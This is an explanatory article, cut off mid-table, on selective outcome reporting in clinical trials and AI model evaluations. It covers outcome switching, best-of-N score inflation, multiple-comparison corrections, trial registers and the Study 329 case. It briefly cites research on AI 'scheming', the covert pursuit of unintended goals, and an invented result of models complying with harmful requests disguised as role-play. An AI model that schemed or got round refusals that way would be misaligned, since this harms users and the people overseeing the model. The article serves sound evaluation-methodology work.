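# Selective outcome reporting in AI evaluations, and gaps between summaries and full results

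## What selective outcome reporting is and where it enters an AI evaluation report

Selective outcome reporting means publishing or emphasizing some of a study's results over others because of how they turned out. The term comes from medicine, where researchers compare the outcomes a clinical trial was designed to measure with those later published. The same problem can arise when a company, government institute or academic group tests an AI model on many tasks and then summarizes the tests in a paragraph or chart. The summary can give a false overall impression even if every number in it is correct.

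Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company compares a new model with the one it replaces.

| What the company measured | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs fixed | 52% | 61% |
| Science questions answered correctly | 78% | 79% |
| Long office tasks finished without help | 34% | 31% |
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 97% |
| Harmful requests refused when the user disguises them as role-play | 88% | 74% |
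| Answers that cite an invented source | 9% | 15% |

The company could announce that its new model fixes 61% of software bugs, up from 52%, and refuses 97% of harmful requests. A critic with the same table could write that the model complies with about one in four harmful requests when the user disguises them as role-play, more than double the old rate, and that it makes up sources more often. Although both accounts are true, people who read only the announcement will think the new model is better and slightly safer than the old one, while those who read only the critic will think it is worse. Both accounts also leave out the results on the office tasks.

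### The terms

An outcome is one thing a study measures in order to answer its question, and its definition has to cover what the researchers measure, how and when. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, worked through 3,424 outcomes from 225 trials and settled on six elements:

- the domain, such as depression
- the specific measurement, such as a named questionnaire
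- the metric, such as the score on a given date or the change since the start
- any cutoff
- whether the value is continuous or a category
- the time point

Leaving some of these open lets researchers choose which of many results to report. A trial that registers only "PHQ-9", a depression questionnaire, at weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12 could report any of up to 27 results and still match its registration. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis that applied eight definitions of bleeding to one trial's data. The odds ratio compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 when they are the same. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, so the treatment effect looked large under one definition and close to nothing under another.

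"Harmful requests refused" in the invented table is just as vague. It leaves open which requests the testers sent, who graded the answers, whether a partial answer with a warning counts as a refusal, and whether a separate safety filter was running.

The primary outcome is the one researchers name in advance to answer the study's main question. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, says researchers should also use it to calculate how many participants they need. Secondary outcomes are the supporting or additional ones they also name in advance. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the equivalent for trial plans, recommends a single primary outcome, because naming several makes selective reporting more likely and leaves readers unsure what to conclude when the results disagree. The invented table has no primary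 outcome, so the company and the critic could each pick the row they preferred without breaking a commitment.

A post hoc analysis is one that the analyst chose after seeing the results. If a company notices that its model's gain in bug fixing is much larger for one programming language and reports only that language, the analysis is post hoc. The result may be a useful lead, but it is weak confirmation, because an analyst who tries enough subsets will find a flattering one by chance.

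Outcome switching is an undisclosed change of the primary outcome between the plan and the report. A disclosed change doesn't count, because researchers sometimes have good reason to change the outcome. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the example of a trial in which fewer patients were dying than expected. The monitoring board noticed this while still blind to which group was which. The trial could no longer answer its question with deaths alone, so the steering committee added a second primary outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions, and the researchers explained the change in their report.

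Spin is wording or emphasis that makes results look more favourable than the data warrant. Some medical researchers use a narrower definition. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* looks only at trials whose primary outcome showed no statistically significant difference, and counts as spin anything that stresses a benefit despite that result or distracts readers from it. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, include any reporting practice that distorts interpretation in a favourable direction. Their definition suits AI better because few AI evaluations have a primary outcome. Prieto and colleagues also list "reverse spin", where authors play down a statistically significant finding.

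### Five forms of switching

Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, sorted switches of the primary outcome into five categories. For each category, the table gives their count, from studies that together covered 1,288 trials, and the nearest AI equivalent. In the right-hand column, a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.

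| Change to the primary outcome | Trials | Equivalent in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 116 (9%) | A planned or customary benchmark is missing from the release |
| Added | 173 (13%) | A benchmark picked after the scores came in appears in the main table |
| Demoted to secondary | 94 (7%) | A result meant for the main table turns up in an appendix |
| Promoted from secondary | 63 (5%) | A side test with a good score becomes the headline figure |
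| Measured at another time | 105 (8%) | The score comes from another version of the model, or from more attempts |

The counts are probably too low, because some of the underlying studies did not record every category. A trial can also fall into more than one category.

Dropped benchmarks are easy to find in AI. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The most likely reason is that several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so it no longer separates them, and developers have moved to harder tests. But the paper also allows that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of cost or positioning, and readers can't tell from a missing score which reason applies.

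In a clinical trial, an outcome "measured at another time" might be pain reported at one hour instead of at 24. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent is a result from another checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model from a particular moment in its development. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The name "Mythos Preview" without a checkpoint therefore doesn't fully identify what AISI tested.

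The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. Either figure is a fair measure of whether the model can do the task, but a developer who planned to report one and published the other would have switched outcomes, even if the outcome's name stayed the same. The same switch is possible with the token budget, a cap on how much text the model may produce while it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used 16,000 reasoning tokens per call because earlier work reported that accuracy on one hard exam peaks at that budget. Picking a setting by its effect on a score could be a form of selection, but the paper gives the number and the reason, so a reader can allow for it.

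In medicine, an accusation of outcome switching rests on the registered plan. Prieto and colleagues warn that a mismatch between plan and paper doesn't establish bias on its own. One also has to know when the change happened and what the researchers had seen by then. When an AI developer has published no plan, outsiders can only compare a release with the company's previous one or with a rival's. A difference may justify a question to the company, but it can't show that anyone switched outcomes.

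### The layers of an AI report

A major AI release usually has three layers of documentation, each more detailed than the last. The launch post, a web page for customers and journalists, tends to include a summary table of benchmark scores. The system card describes the developer's tests of the model's capabilities and safety, with a summary at the front, a long body and appendices. The raw logs record every prompt, answer and grade, and mostly stay inside the company.

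The role-play result in the invented table loses detail at each stage of reporting, although nobody writes anything untrue. The logs hold all 1,000 conversations, and anyone with access can read the 260 that contain a harmful answer. An appendix sorts these 260 by subject and shows that most concern weapons. The body of the system card reports that 74% of the conversations had no harmful answer and mentions that the testers had switched the safety filter off. The card's summary reduces this to "some weakness under role-play", and the launch post gives only the 97% for undisguised requests.

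Reports can easily leave out test conditions. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which covers older models, found that OpenAI had reported o1's dangerous capabilities both with and without safeguards. Anthropic gave results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only from versions that seldom refuse, and Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. Comparing those companies' figures would therefore have meant comparing different outcomes. Reports can also leave out details about the comparison group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, objects to claims that a model scores "above human average" when the report doesn't define the humans' level of expertise.

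A summary's claim about a whole domain, such as bias, can rest on only one or two benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists the tests behind recent releases. Accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

The results a developer puts in the top layer also shape later research. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) chose part of its sample from the headline tables of five release reports, keeping the benchmarks that appeared in at least two of them. This is a sensible way to find the benchmarks developers rely on, but this method misses any benchmark that all the reports leave to an appendix.

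### Who gains from which result

A developer benefits when its model looks capable, because capability sells, and when it looks harmless, because a dangerous finding can delay a launch or attract regulators. These incentives can conflict when the same skill is both useful and dangerous. A model that is good at finding bugs, for example, is probably good at finding the ones an attacker could use. The company then has a strong reason to work hard on elicitation (the prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts that bring out a model's best performance) for its coding results, and less reason to do so for its hacking test. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried before they take a low score on a danger test as reassurance. They also need an explanation when the score is high. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that the dangerous-capability results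 published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often look strong, and that the companies usually don't explain why these results indicate safety.

How far developers act on these incentives is harder to establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product ships on time. In the opinion of one benchmark developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), corporate safety benchmarks are part of a PR campaign. According to *GardenBench* (2026), outside researchers have reported lower scores on certain benchmarks than the models' makers did. Selective reporting would produce that pattern, but so would an innocent difference in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions during a test.

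*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks whose scores AI companies publish and once from ten whose scores they don't. If companies were tuning their models to the published tests or reporting strategically, the published set should make the models look stronger. The difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against large, widespread distortion, but the method is coarse. A benchmark counted as published if any leading company had reported a score on it even once, so the comparison would miss a company that dropped one bad result for one model. It also covers only capability, where developers want high scores, and not findings about danger.

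Researchers and critics have incentives too, and these can favour alarming findings. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that humans didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers stood to win enormous fame if they were right. They noted the most impressive signs, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" at a swan, without asking how often this would happen by chance. The claims collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been cueing them. Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research also relies too heavily on anecdotes. The comparison is an analogy, and their account of motives is about the ape researchers,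 but Terrace's work shows how a full record can undermine conclusions drawn from selected examples.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, suggests that researchers who worry about harmful AI systems may be tempted to stress the systems' limits in the hope of discouraging their use. His main evidence is that scholars kept citing a 2017 demonstration that language models fail on slightly altered reading tests as if it described current systems, although the best score on one version of the test had risen from 39 to 69 out of 100 by 2019. Much of this may be due to slowness rather than motive. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that the median academic evaluation it audited used models about a generation behind the best available, and that just over half of the abstracts generalised to "AI" as a whole. However, its test for a lopsided tone did not support the paper's wider conclusions.

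*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) links overestimating AI to hasty deployment and misplaced reliance, and underestimating it to complacency and too little spending on safety.

### What falls outside the term

Selective reporting differs from fabrication, which is publishing a number that nobody measured, and from contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data. A contaminated score is a real measurement, but it overstates what the model can do on new questions, and publishing every result in full would not correct it.

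Selective outcome reporting is harder to distinguish from honest summarising, since any summary leaves out most of the results. One check is whether the writer would have led with the same rows if the numbers had come out the other way. A company that had decided beforehand to lead with bug fixing and disguised requests would have to announce that its new model fixes 61% of bugs, up from 52%, and refuses 74% of disguised harmful requests, down from 88%. It could still leave the other four rows for later pages. *Writing up your clinical trial report for a scientific journal* advises trial authors who are saving some outcomes for a later paper to state in the main paper that they collected them. A company could do the same in its launch post by listing the remaining tests and linking to the results.

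## How choosing results after seeing them distorts a report

The company in the invented table had six results to choose from. Suppose the new model was actually no better or worse than the old one on any of them, and the company checked each difference for statistical significance. Each check produces a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if no real one exists. By convention, a p-value of 5% or less counts as significant, so each check has a 5% chance of a false positive, a significant result when there is no real difference. Over six independent checks, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%.

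### Counting false positives

The formula behind that figure is short. If a is the significance level, one test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a. If the tests are independent, all k of them avoid one with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^k

For 20 tests at a = 0.05, (0.95)^20 is about 0.36, so the chance is about 64%.

That 64% covers differences in either direction. A company looking only for gains would find at least one false gain about 40% of the time, and a critic looking only for losses would have the same chance of finding a false loss. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, also counts only errors in a drug's favour. It gives a 22% chance of at least one such error across ten independent outcomes, compared with 40% if errors in both directions are counted.

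The simplest multiple-comparison correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 tests the new threshold is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. It works because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, and 20 × 0.0025 is 0.05. (The name honours Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, but according to *Etymologia* (2015) the first attribution is to Olive Jean Dunn.)

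Benchmark scores are rarely independent, since a model that is good at one coding test is usually good at the next. If all 20 tests were copies of one another, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of a false positive would stay at 5%. If the tests are related but not identical, the chance is between 5% and 64%. Bonferroni's threshold still keeps it at or below 5%, but is stricter than it needs to be. With 20 copies, the chance of a false positive would be only 0.25%.

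Both the formula and the correction require k, the number of tests run, but someone reading a launch post knows only how many tests the company published.

### The best of several scores

Reporting only the best result also inflates scores when nobody runs a significance test. Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on 500 questions. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. If the ten scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 2.8 points, above the true accuracy. The developer should therefore expect the best variant to score about 82.8%, even though it will get only 80% of new questions right.

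| Variants tried | Expected excess in the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 4.0 |

A longer test reduces the excess, but halving it takes four times as many questions, so the developer would need 2,000 questions to cut it from 2.8 points to 1.4.

Choosing the highest score inflates the reported result less when the variants are related. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, so if the 500 questions happen to suit one version, they tend to suit all ten. This shared luck is as likely to make all ten scores too low as too high, and only luck that differs between variants can push the highest score above the rest. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the excess from selection is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 2.8 points to 0.9, and for identical variants it is zero.

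The correlation is hard to estimate because it depends on how it is calculated. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied five versions of one open model that differed only in their final training. With all the test questions pooled, the correlation was 0.90. But the score used for ranking was a plain average of two benchmarks, with 14,042 and 1,319 questions. The smaller benchmark accounted for about 91% of the chance variation in that average, and the versions' results agreed much less on it, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. With a correlation of 0.46, the excess in the ten-variant example would be 2.0 points instead of 0.9. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the larger benchmark's subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample.

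Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden variants it would take before a published lead stopped being good evidence of an advantage. They use 27 as a reference number because Meta tested that many private variants before one release. In their illustrations, 27 related variants require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also audited 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Of these, 391 weren't significant even before any allowance for hidden variants, so making that allowance could change the conclusion for only the other three.

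Ranking creates the same bias even if every developer submits a single model, because the top place tends to go to a model that was both good and lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, using results for 173 systems from February 2026. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, re-ranked the systems on each one, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They estimated that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test of only 50 tasks.

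To test their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The first-place score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction accounts only for luck in which tasks a benchmark contains, not for contamination or selective reporting, which can add to the error.

A developer can avoid most of this distortion by choosing the winner on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. The best of the ten variants would then score 80% on average. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply this idea to prompts and other settings that developers tune against a benchmark. They set aside questions that weren't used for tuning, then repeatedly split these into one part for choosing and another for scoring, so that the result doesn't depend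 on a single split.

### Flexible analysis

Researchers decide what to exclude, what to adjust for and when to stop collecting data, and each decision may have several reasonable answers. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that such choices can produce a statistically significant result for an impossible effect, in this case that listening to a song makes people younger. It reported that 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.04.

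That account was true but left out a good deal. The study had 34 students and a third song. The researchers had also asked about many other things, including political orientation and the square root of 100, and they had checked for significance after about every ten participants without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues also simulated several kinds of flexibility, running 15,000 experiments for each. The data were random, with no real effect, and each experiment started with two groups of 20. The table shows the share of experiments that produced at least one result significant at the 5% level.

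| What the researcher was free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test two related measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test failed | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender in different ways, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

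AI evaluations allow similar choices. A tester can report either of two benchmarks or their average, run more questions when a difference isn't yet significant, remove tasks that look broken, or drop one of three prompts. Researchers who use language models as instruments also choose the model and the prompt.

The Bonferroni correction is little help here, because nobody can say how many choices to divide the significance threshold by. Simmons and colleagues rejected it for that reason and proposed disclosure instead. Authors would list every measure and condition, starting each list with the word "only" so that leaving something out would make the statement false. They would also report results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. Simmons and colleagues doubted that publishing the raw data would be enough. A reader would have to rerun the analysis to discover that fathers' ages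 mattered, and a journal that let authors leave a condition out of the paper would presumably let them leave it out of the data too. The same problems arise when a developer publishes its logs without a list of the tests it ran.

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), by Leech and colleagues, is the fullest catalogue of such practices in machine learning. It describes more than 40 that fall short of outright fraud but can undermine a reported result, and sorts them into contamination, cherry-picking and misreporting. Cherry-picking means choosing favourable runs, settings, benchmarks or rival systems, and includes tuning one's own system carefully while leaving the comparison system at weak settings. Best-of-N scores and most of the freedoms that Simmons and colleagues simulated are forms of cherry-picking. Misreporting means calculating or presenting results in a misleading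 way.

### Missing a real danger

When evaluators test whether a model is dangerous, missing a real effect may be a worse mistake than reporting a false one. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and small samples and strict significance thresholds both reduce it.

In an invented uplift study, 50 people attempt a hazardous laboratory task with a model's help and 50 attempt it without. If the model doubles the true success rate from 20% to 40%, the measured difference will vary around 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. It has to exceed about 18 points to be significant at the 5% level, which happens 59% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, it has to exceed about 28 points, and the study will detect the doubling only 19% of the time.

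| People in each group | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 5% |
| 50 | 59% | 19% |
| 80 | 79% | 39% |
| 160 | 98% | 82% |

Researchers who plan the correction can recruit enough people to make up for it, in this case about twice as many, but those who add it after collecting the data can't. An unplanned correction also gives analysts another choice to make after seeing the results, and one who hopes for a reassuring answer can lower the significance threshold by counting more outcomes. OpenAI's biology study of GPT-4 led to a dispute over a correction of this kind.

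The harm from correcting for multiple comparisons depends heavily on sample size. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* concludes that a Bonferroni correction may do little harm with tens of thousands of participants, but causes more real effects to be missed as the sample shrinks. A stricter threshold is usually workable for a benchmark with thousands of questions but not for a trial with a few dozen volunteers.

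Other corrections reduce statistical power less. In Holm's procedure, which the FDA guidance describes, only the smallest p-value has to pass Bonferroni's threshold. The next smallest is compared with the significance level divided by one fewer test, and so on until one fails. This protects against false positives just as well and detects more real effects. Researchers can also put their outcomes in order beforehand and test each at the full 5%, stopping at the first failure. In the uplift study, naming task success as the first outcome would have kept its power at 59%.

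Requiring several tests to agree also makes a real danger easier to miss. If a developer treats a model as dangerous only when two independent tests both show an effect, and each test has 80% power, the developer will recognise a real danger 64% of the time.

For side effects in drug trials, the FDA's older guidance on statistical principles accepts corrections for multiple comparisons but warns that missing a real effect "is usually of more concern". It prefers confidence intervals, which show the range of effects consistent with the data. The same problem can arise in an AI study. If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 16 of 50 succeed with it, the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from 5 percentage points worse to 29 points better, so the study can't rule out that the model more than doubles the success rate. A summary that reported only "no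 significant uplift" would omit that possibility.

Choosing a larger sample size in advance leaves the false-positive rate at 5% and makes real effects easier to find. Yet concern about false positives can become an excuse for small studies. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 paper that cited their earlier work to argue that a larger sample might have biased its results towards a false positive.

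### How often, and on purpose?

None of these calculations shows how common the problem is. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many articles cited the 2011 paper as if it showed a high rate of false findings in psychology. The 61% applies only when there is no real effect and the researcher uses all four freedoms. Suppose every researcher used all four and detected real effects 80% of the time. Then 43% of their significant findings would be false if half of the ideas they tested were correct, and 8% if nine in ten were. The simulations can't establish which of these is closer to the truth, or how many researchers use these freedoms. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at interim results before deciding when to stop collecting data, but that figure covers one practice in one field.

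The mathematics also cannot establish intent. Simmons and colleagues assumed that most researchers are honest, and blamed ambiguous choices combined with a wish for significant results. A developer with ten variants will normally release the one that scored highest, which is a sensible way to choose a product. If it then publishes that same score, the figure will be about 2.8 points too high, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

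## Clinical trial registers: how they work and what comparing them with papers has shown

Measuring how often researchers report selectively requires a record of what they originally planned to measure. For many clinical trials, researchers create this record by describing the trial in a public register, ideally before the first patient joins. Anyone can later compare the entry with the published paper.

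### From the first entry to the results

A register is a database with one entry for each trial. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a search platform that covers about 20 registers around the world.

In an invented trial of a drug to prevent migraines, the researchers create a register entry before enrolling anyone. It names the drug, the comparison group, the planned number of patients and the outcomes. The primary outcome is the change in migraine days, as recorded in patients' diaries, between the four weeks before treatment and weeks 9 to 12. The register also records the date of the entry. The date matters too, because researchers who register after seeing their results can write a plan to fit those results.

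An entry is often only a few lines long, so it leaves many decisions open. Some patients will stop filling in their diaries, and the researchers could leave these patients out, assume that they didn't improve or estimate the missing days. They could also choose whether to adjust for age. To limit this freedom, researchers also write a statistical analysis plan, a longer document that fixes which tests they will run on which data.

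If the diary proves too burdensome and the researchers replace it with a weekly phone call, they update the entry, and the register keeps the old version with its date. Jones and colleagues note that a register must save this history to get WHO approval. Researchers often edit entries, so an entry without its history would prove little. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of ClinicalTrials.gov in which 32% of trials changed their primary outcome between their start and completion dates.

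In a blinded trial, patients and doctors don't know who is getting the drug, and the people planning the analysis shouldn't know either. The planners can look at all the patients' diaries together and exclude one hospital's unusable entries without knowing whether this makes the drug look better or worse. They learn which patients were in which group only after the data and the plan are final.

The researchers then report the result for every outcome in the entry, even if it is disappointing, and label any other analysis post hoc. They can do this in the paper and, in many registers, in the entry itself, though few report results in the entry. Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, examined 251 drug trials that had already appeared as papers or preprints (drafts posted online before peer review). Of the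 164 in registers with space for results, only 27 had results posted there.

### Who makes researchers register

Researchers seldom used registers until journal editors required them to. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the leading general medical journals, announced that it would make registration before enrolment a condition of publication, starting in 2005. Researchers follow the rule because they want to publish in those journals, so it has little effect on a company that doesn't intend to publish.

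US law closed part of that gap. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) covers most trials of drugs and devices regulated by the agency, except the earliest safety tests. It requires the people responsible for a trial to register it on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and generally to post results on the site within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The agency can fine those who don't. A trial registered two weeks after enrolment began would meet the legal deadline but break the editors' rule.

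Registering a trial fixes its plan but doesn't ensure that the plan is good or that the report follows it. The SPIRIT checklist covers what a trial plan should contain, and CONSORT covers what a trial report should contain. New editions of both came out in 2025, with 34 items in SPIRIT and 30 in CONSORT. Both now include a section on open science that covers registration and access to the protocol (the full trial plan) and the statistical analysis plan. Under CONSORT, authors should also disclose and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses. The checklists carry no penalties of their own, so they depend on editors and reviewers who are willing to compare the register entry with the manuscript.

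Many journals that require trials to be registered evidently still publish some that aren't. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, looked at trials published from 2017 to 2021 in 12 journals on digestive and liver disease. Ten of the journals required registration, but Shang and colleagues could not find a registration for 41 of the 282 trials published in those ten (15%). Compliance can be much worse in other fields. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2024 study of 361 trials of exercise for back pain, only 23% of which were registered before they started.

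### Study 329

In 2001, Martin Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, was safe and effective for depressed adolescents. Their trial, known as Study 329, had recruited 275 patients aged 12 to 18 between 1994 and 1997, before ClinicalTrials.gov existed. But the drug's maker, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK), had written a protocol and a long internal report on the results. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) used these documents and the patients' data to redo the analysis as the protocol specified.

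The protocol listed two primary outcomes and six secondary ones. Both primary outcomes were based on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52. One was the average fall in score over eight weeks. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or dropped to 8 or below. The protocol defined a 4-point advantage over placebo as large enough to matter to patients.

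| Group | Average fall in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | 10.7 | 9.1 to 12.3 |
| Imipramine, an older antidepressant | 9.0 | 7.4 to 10.5 |
| Placebo | 9.1 | 7.5 to 10.7 |

Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, and the three groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.20). They also didn't differ significantly in the share of responders or in any secondary outcome that measured the drugs' benefits.

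The 2001 paper reached its conclusion through other measures. In its internal report, the company tested 28 variables, comparing two drugs with placebo on two versions of the data, for a total of 112 comparisons. One version used only the patients still in the trial, and the other also included those who had left, using their last scores. The paper presented eight variables and reported significant results only for the four that weren't in the protocol. With 28 independent measures and no real effect, one round of testing would produce at least one false positive 76% of the time. These measures were related, which lowers that figure, but the second drug and the second version of the data gave the company more chances of a false positive. Keller and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests.

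The protocol also said to test the three groups together first, and to compare each drug with placebo only if that test was significant. The paper skipped the first test and went straight to the separate comparisons. Le Noury and colleagues concede that statisticians disagree about whether the first test is necessary, so this departure is weaker evidence of a problem than the four new outcomes.

Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancy between their efficacy results and those in the company's report, except in the relapse rate, which they calculated differently. Both planned primary outcomes had failed, but the 2001 paper misled readers by presenting four unplanned measures as evidence that the drug worked.

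It is less certain whether anyone chose the four measures because of their results. According to the company's report, the measures came from an analysis plan written about two months before the blind was broken. If so, the people who added them couldn't have known which would favour paroxetine. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it. They also found that the company had changed secondary outcomes before and after it knew which treatment each patient had received. A dated register entry with a saved history would have shown when each change happened.

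The researchers also made one change to the trial properly. Recruitment was slow, so they checked the scores of 189 patients without seeing which group each patient was in. The scores varied less than expected, with a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 10, which meant a smaller trial could still detect a 4-point difference. They amended the protocol and cut the target from 300 patients to 275.

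Keller and several of his co-authors defended their choice of measures by arguing that the Hamilton scale had serious limitations in younger patients. In a reply in *Study 329*, Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016) pointed out that two of the added measures came from the Hamilton scale itself, while none of the discarded secondary outcomes did. They also wrote that the four measures with significant results reached significance only in week eight, not in any of the seven earlier weekly assessments. GSK maintained that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors".

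The paper's account of side effects was selective too. It listed only those that affected more than 5% of patients, and the company's coding system had classed suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original words without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and found more suicidal thinking and behaviour among patients on paroxetine than among those on placebo. Their analysis of harms depended more on judgement than their analysis of efficacy. The protocol hadn't said which coding system to use, and they ran no significance tests on harms. They read the full files of only 93 patients, chosen because they had left the trial or become suicidal, but they published their coding so that others could redo it.

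The 2001 paper is still in the literature. In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents and an allegation that it had helped prepare a misleading article. The journal took no action on the paper until 30 September 2025, when it published an expression of concern, three weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher to force a retraction. Jon Jureidini, one of the reanalysts, told Retraction Watch that he thought the lawsuit had prompted the notice (*Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge has since dismissed the case (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

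### How often papers depart from the plan

Reanalysing Study 329 took years and involved about 77,000 pages of patient records. Checking only whether a paper's primary outcome matches the planned one is much quicker, and researchers have done it for thousands of trials.

The first large comparison used trial protocols rather than registers. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) obtained the protocols of 102 trials from the Danish ethics committees that had approved them in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the published papers had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. The odds of being reported in full were higher for statistically significant results than for non-significant ones, by a factor of 2.4 for benefits and 4.7 for harms. When Chan and colleagues asked the trial teams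 about unreported outcomes, 42 of the 49 who answered denied having any, although the documents showed otherwise.

Registers let researchers make such comparisons without an ethics committee's help. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, looked at trials in heart, joint and digestive disease published in 2008 in leading general and specialist journals. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 5% of the trial reports their search found for 2011 to 2015, with no restriction by disease or journal. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, looked at trials for a single disease, as Kapp and colleagues did for COVID-19.

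| Comparison | Field | Trials with a changed primary outcome |
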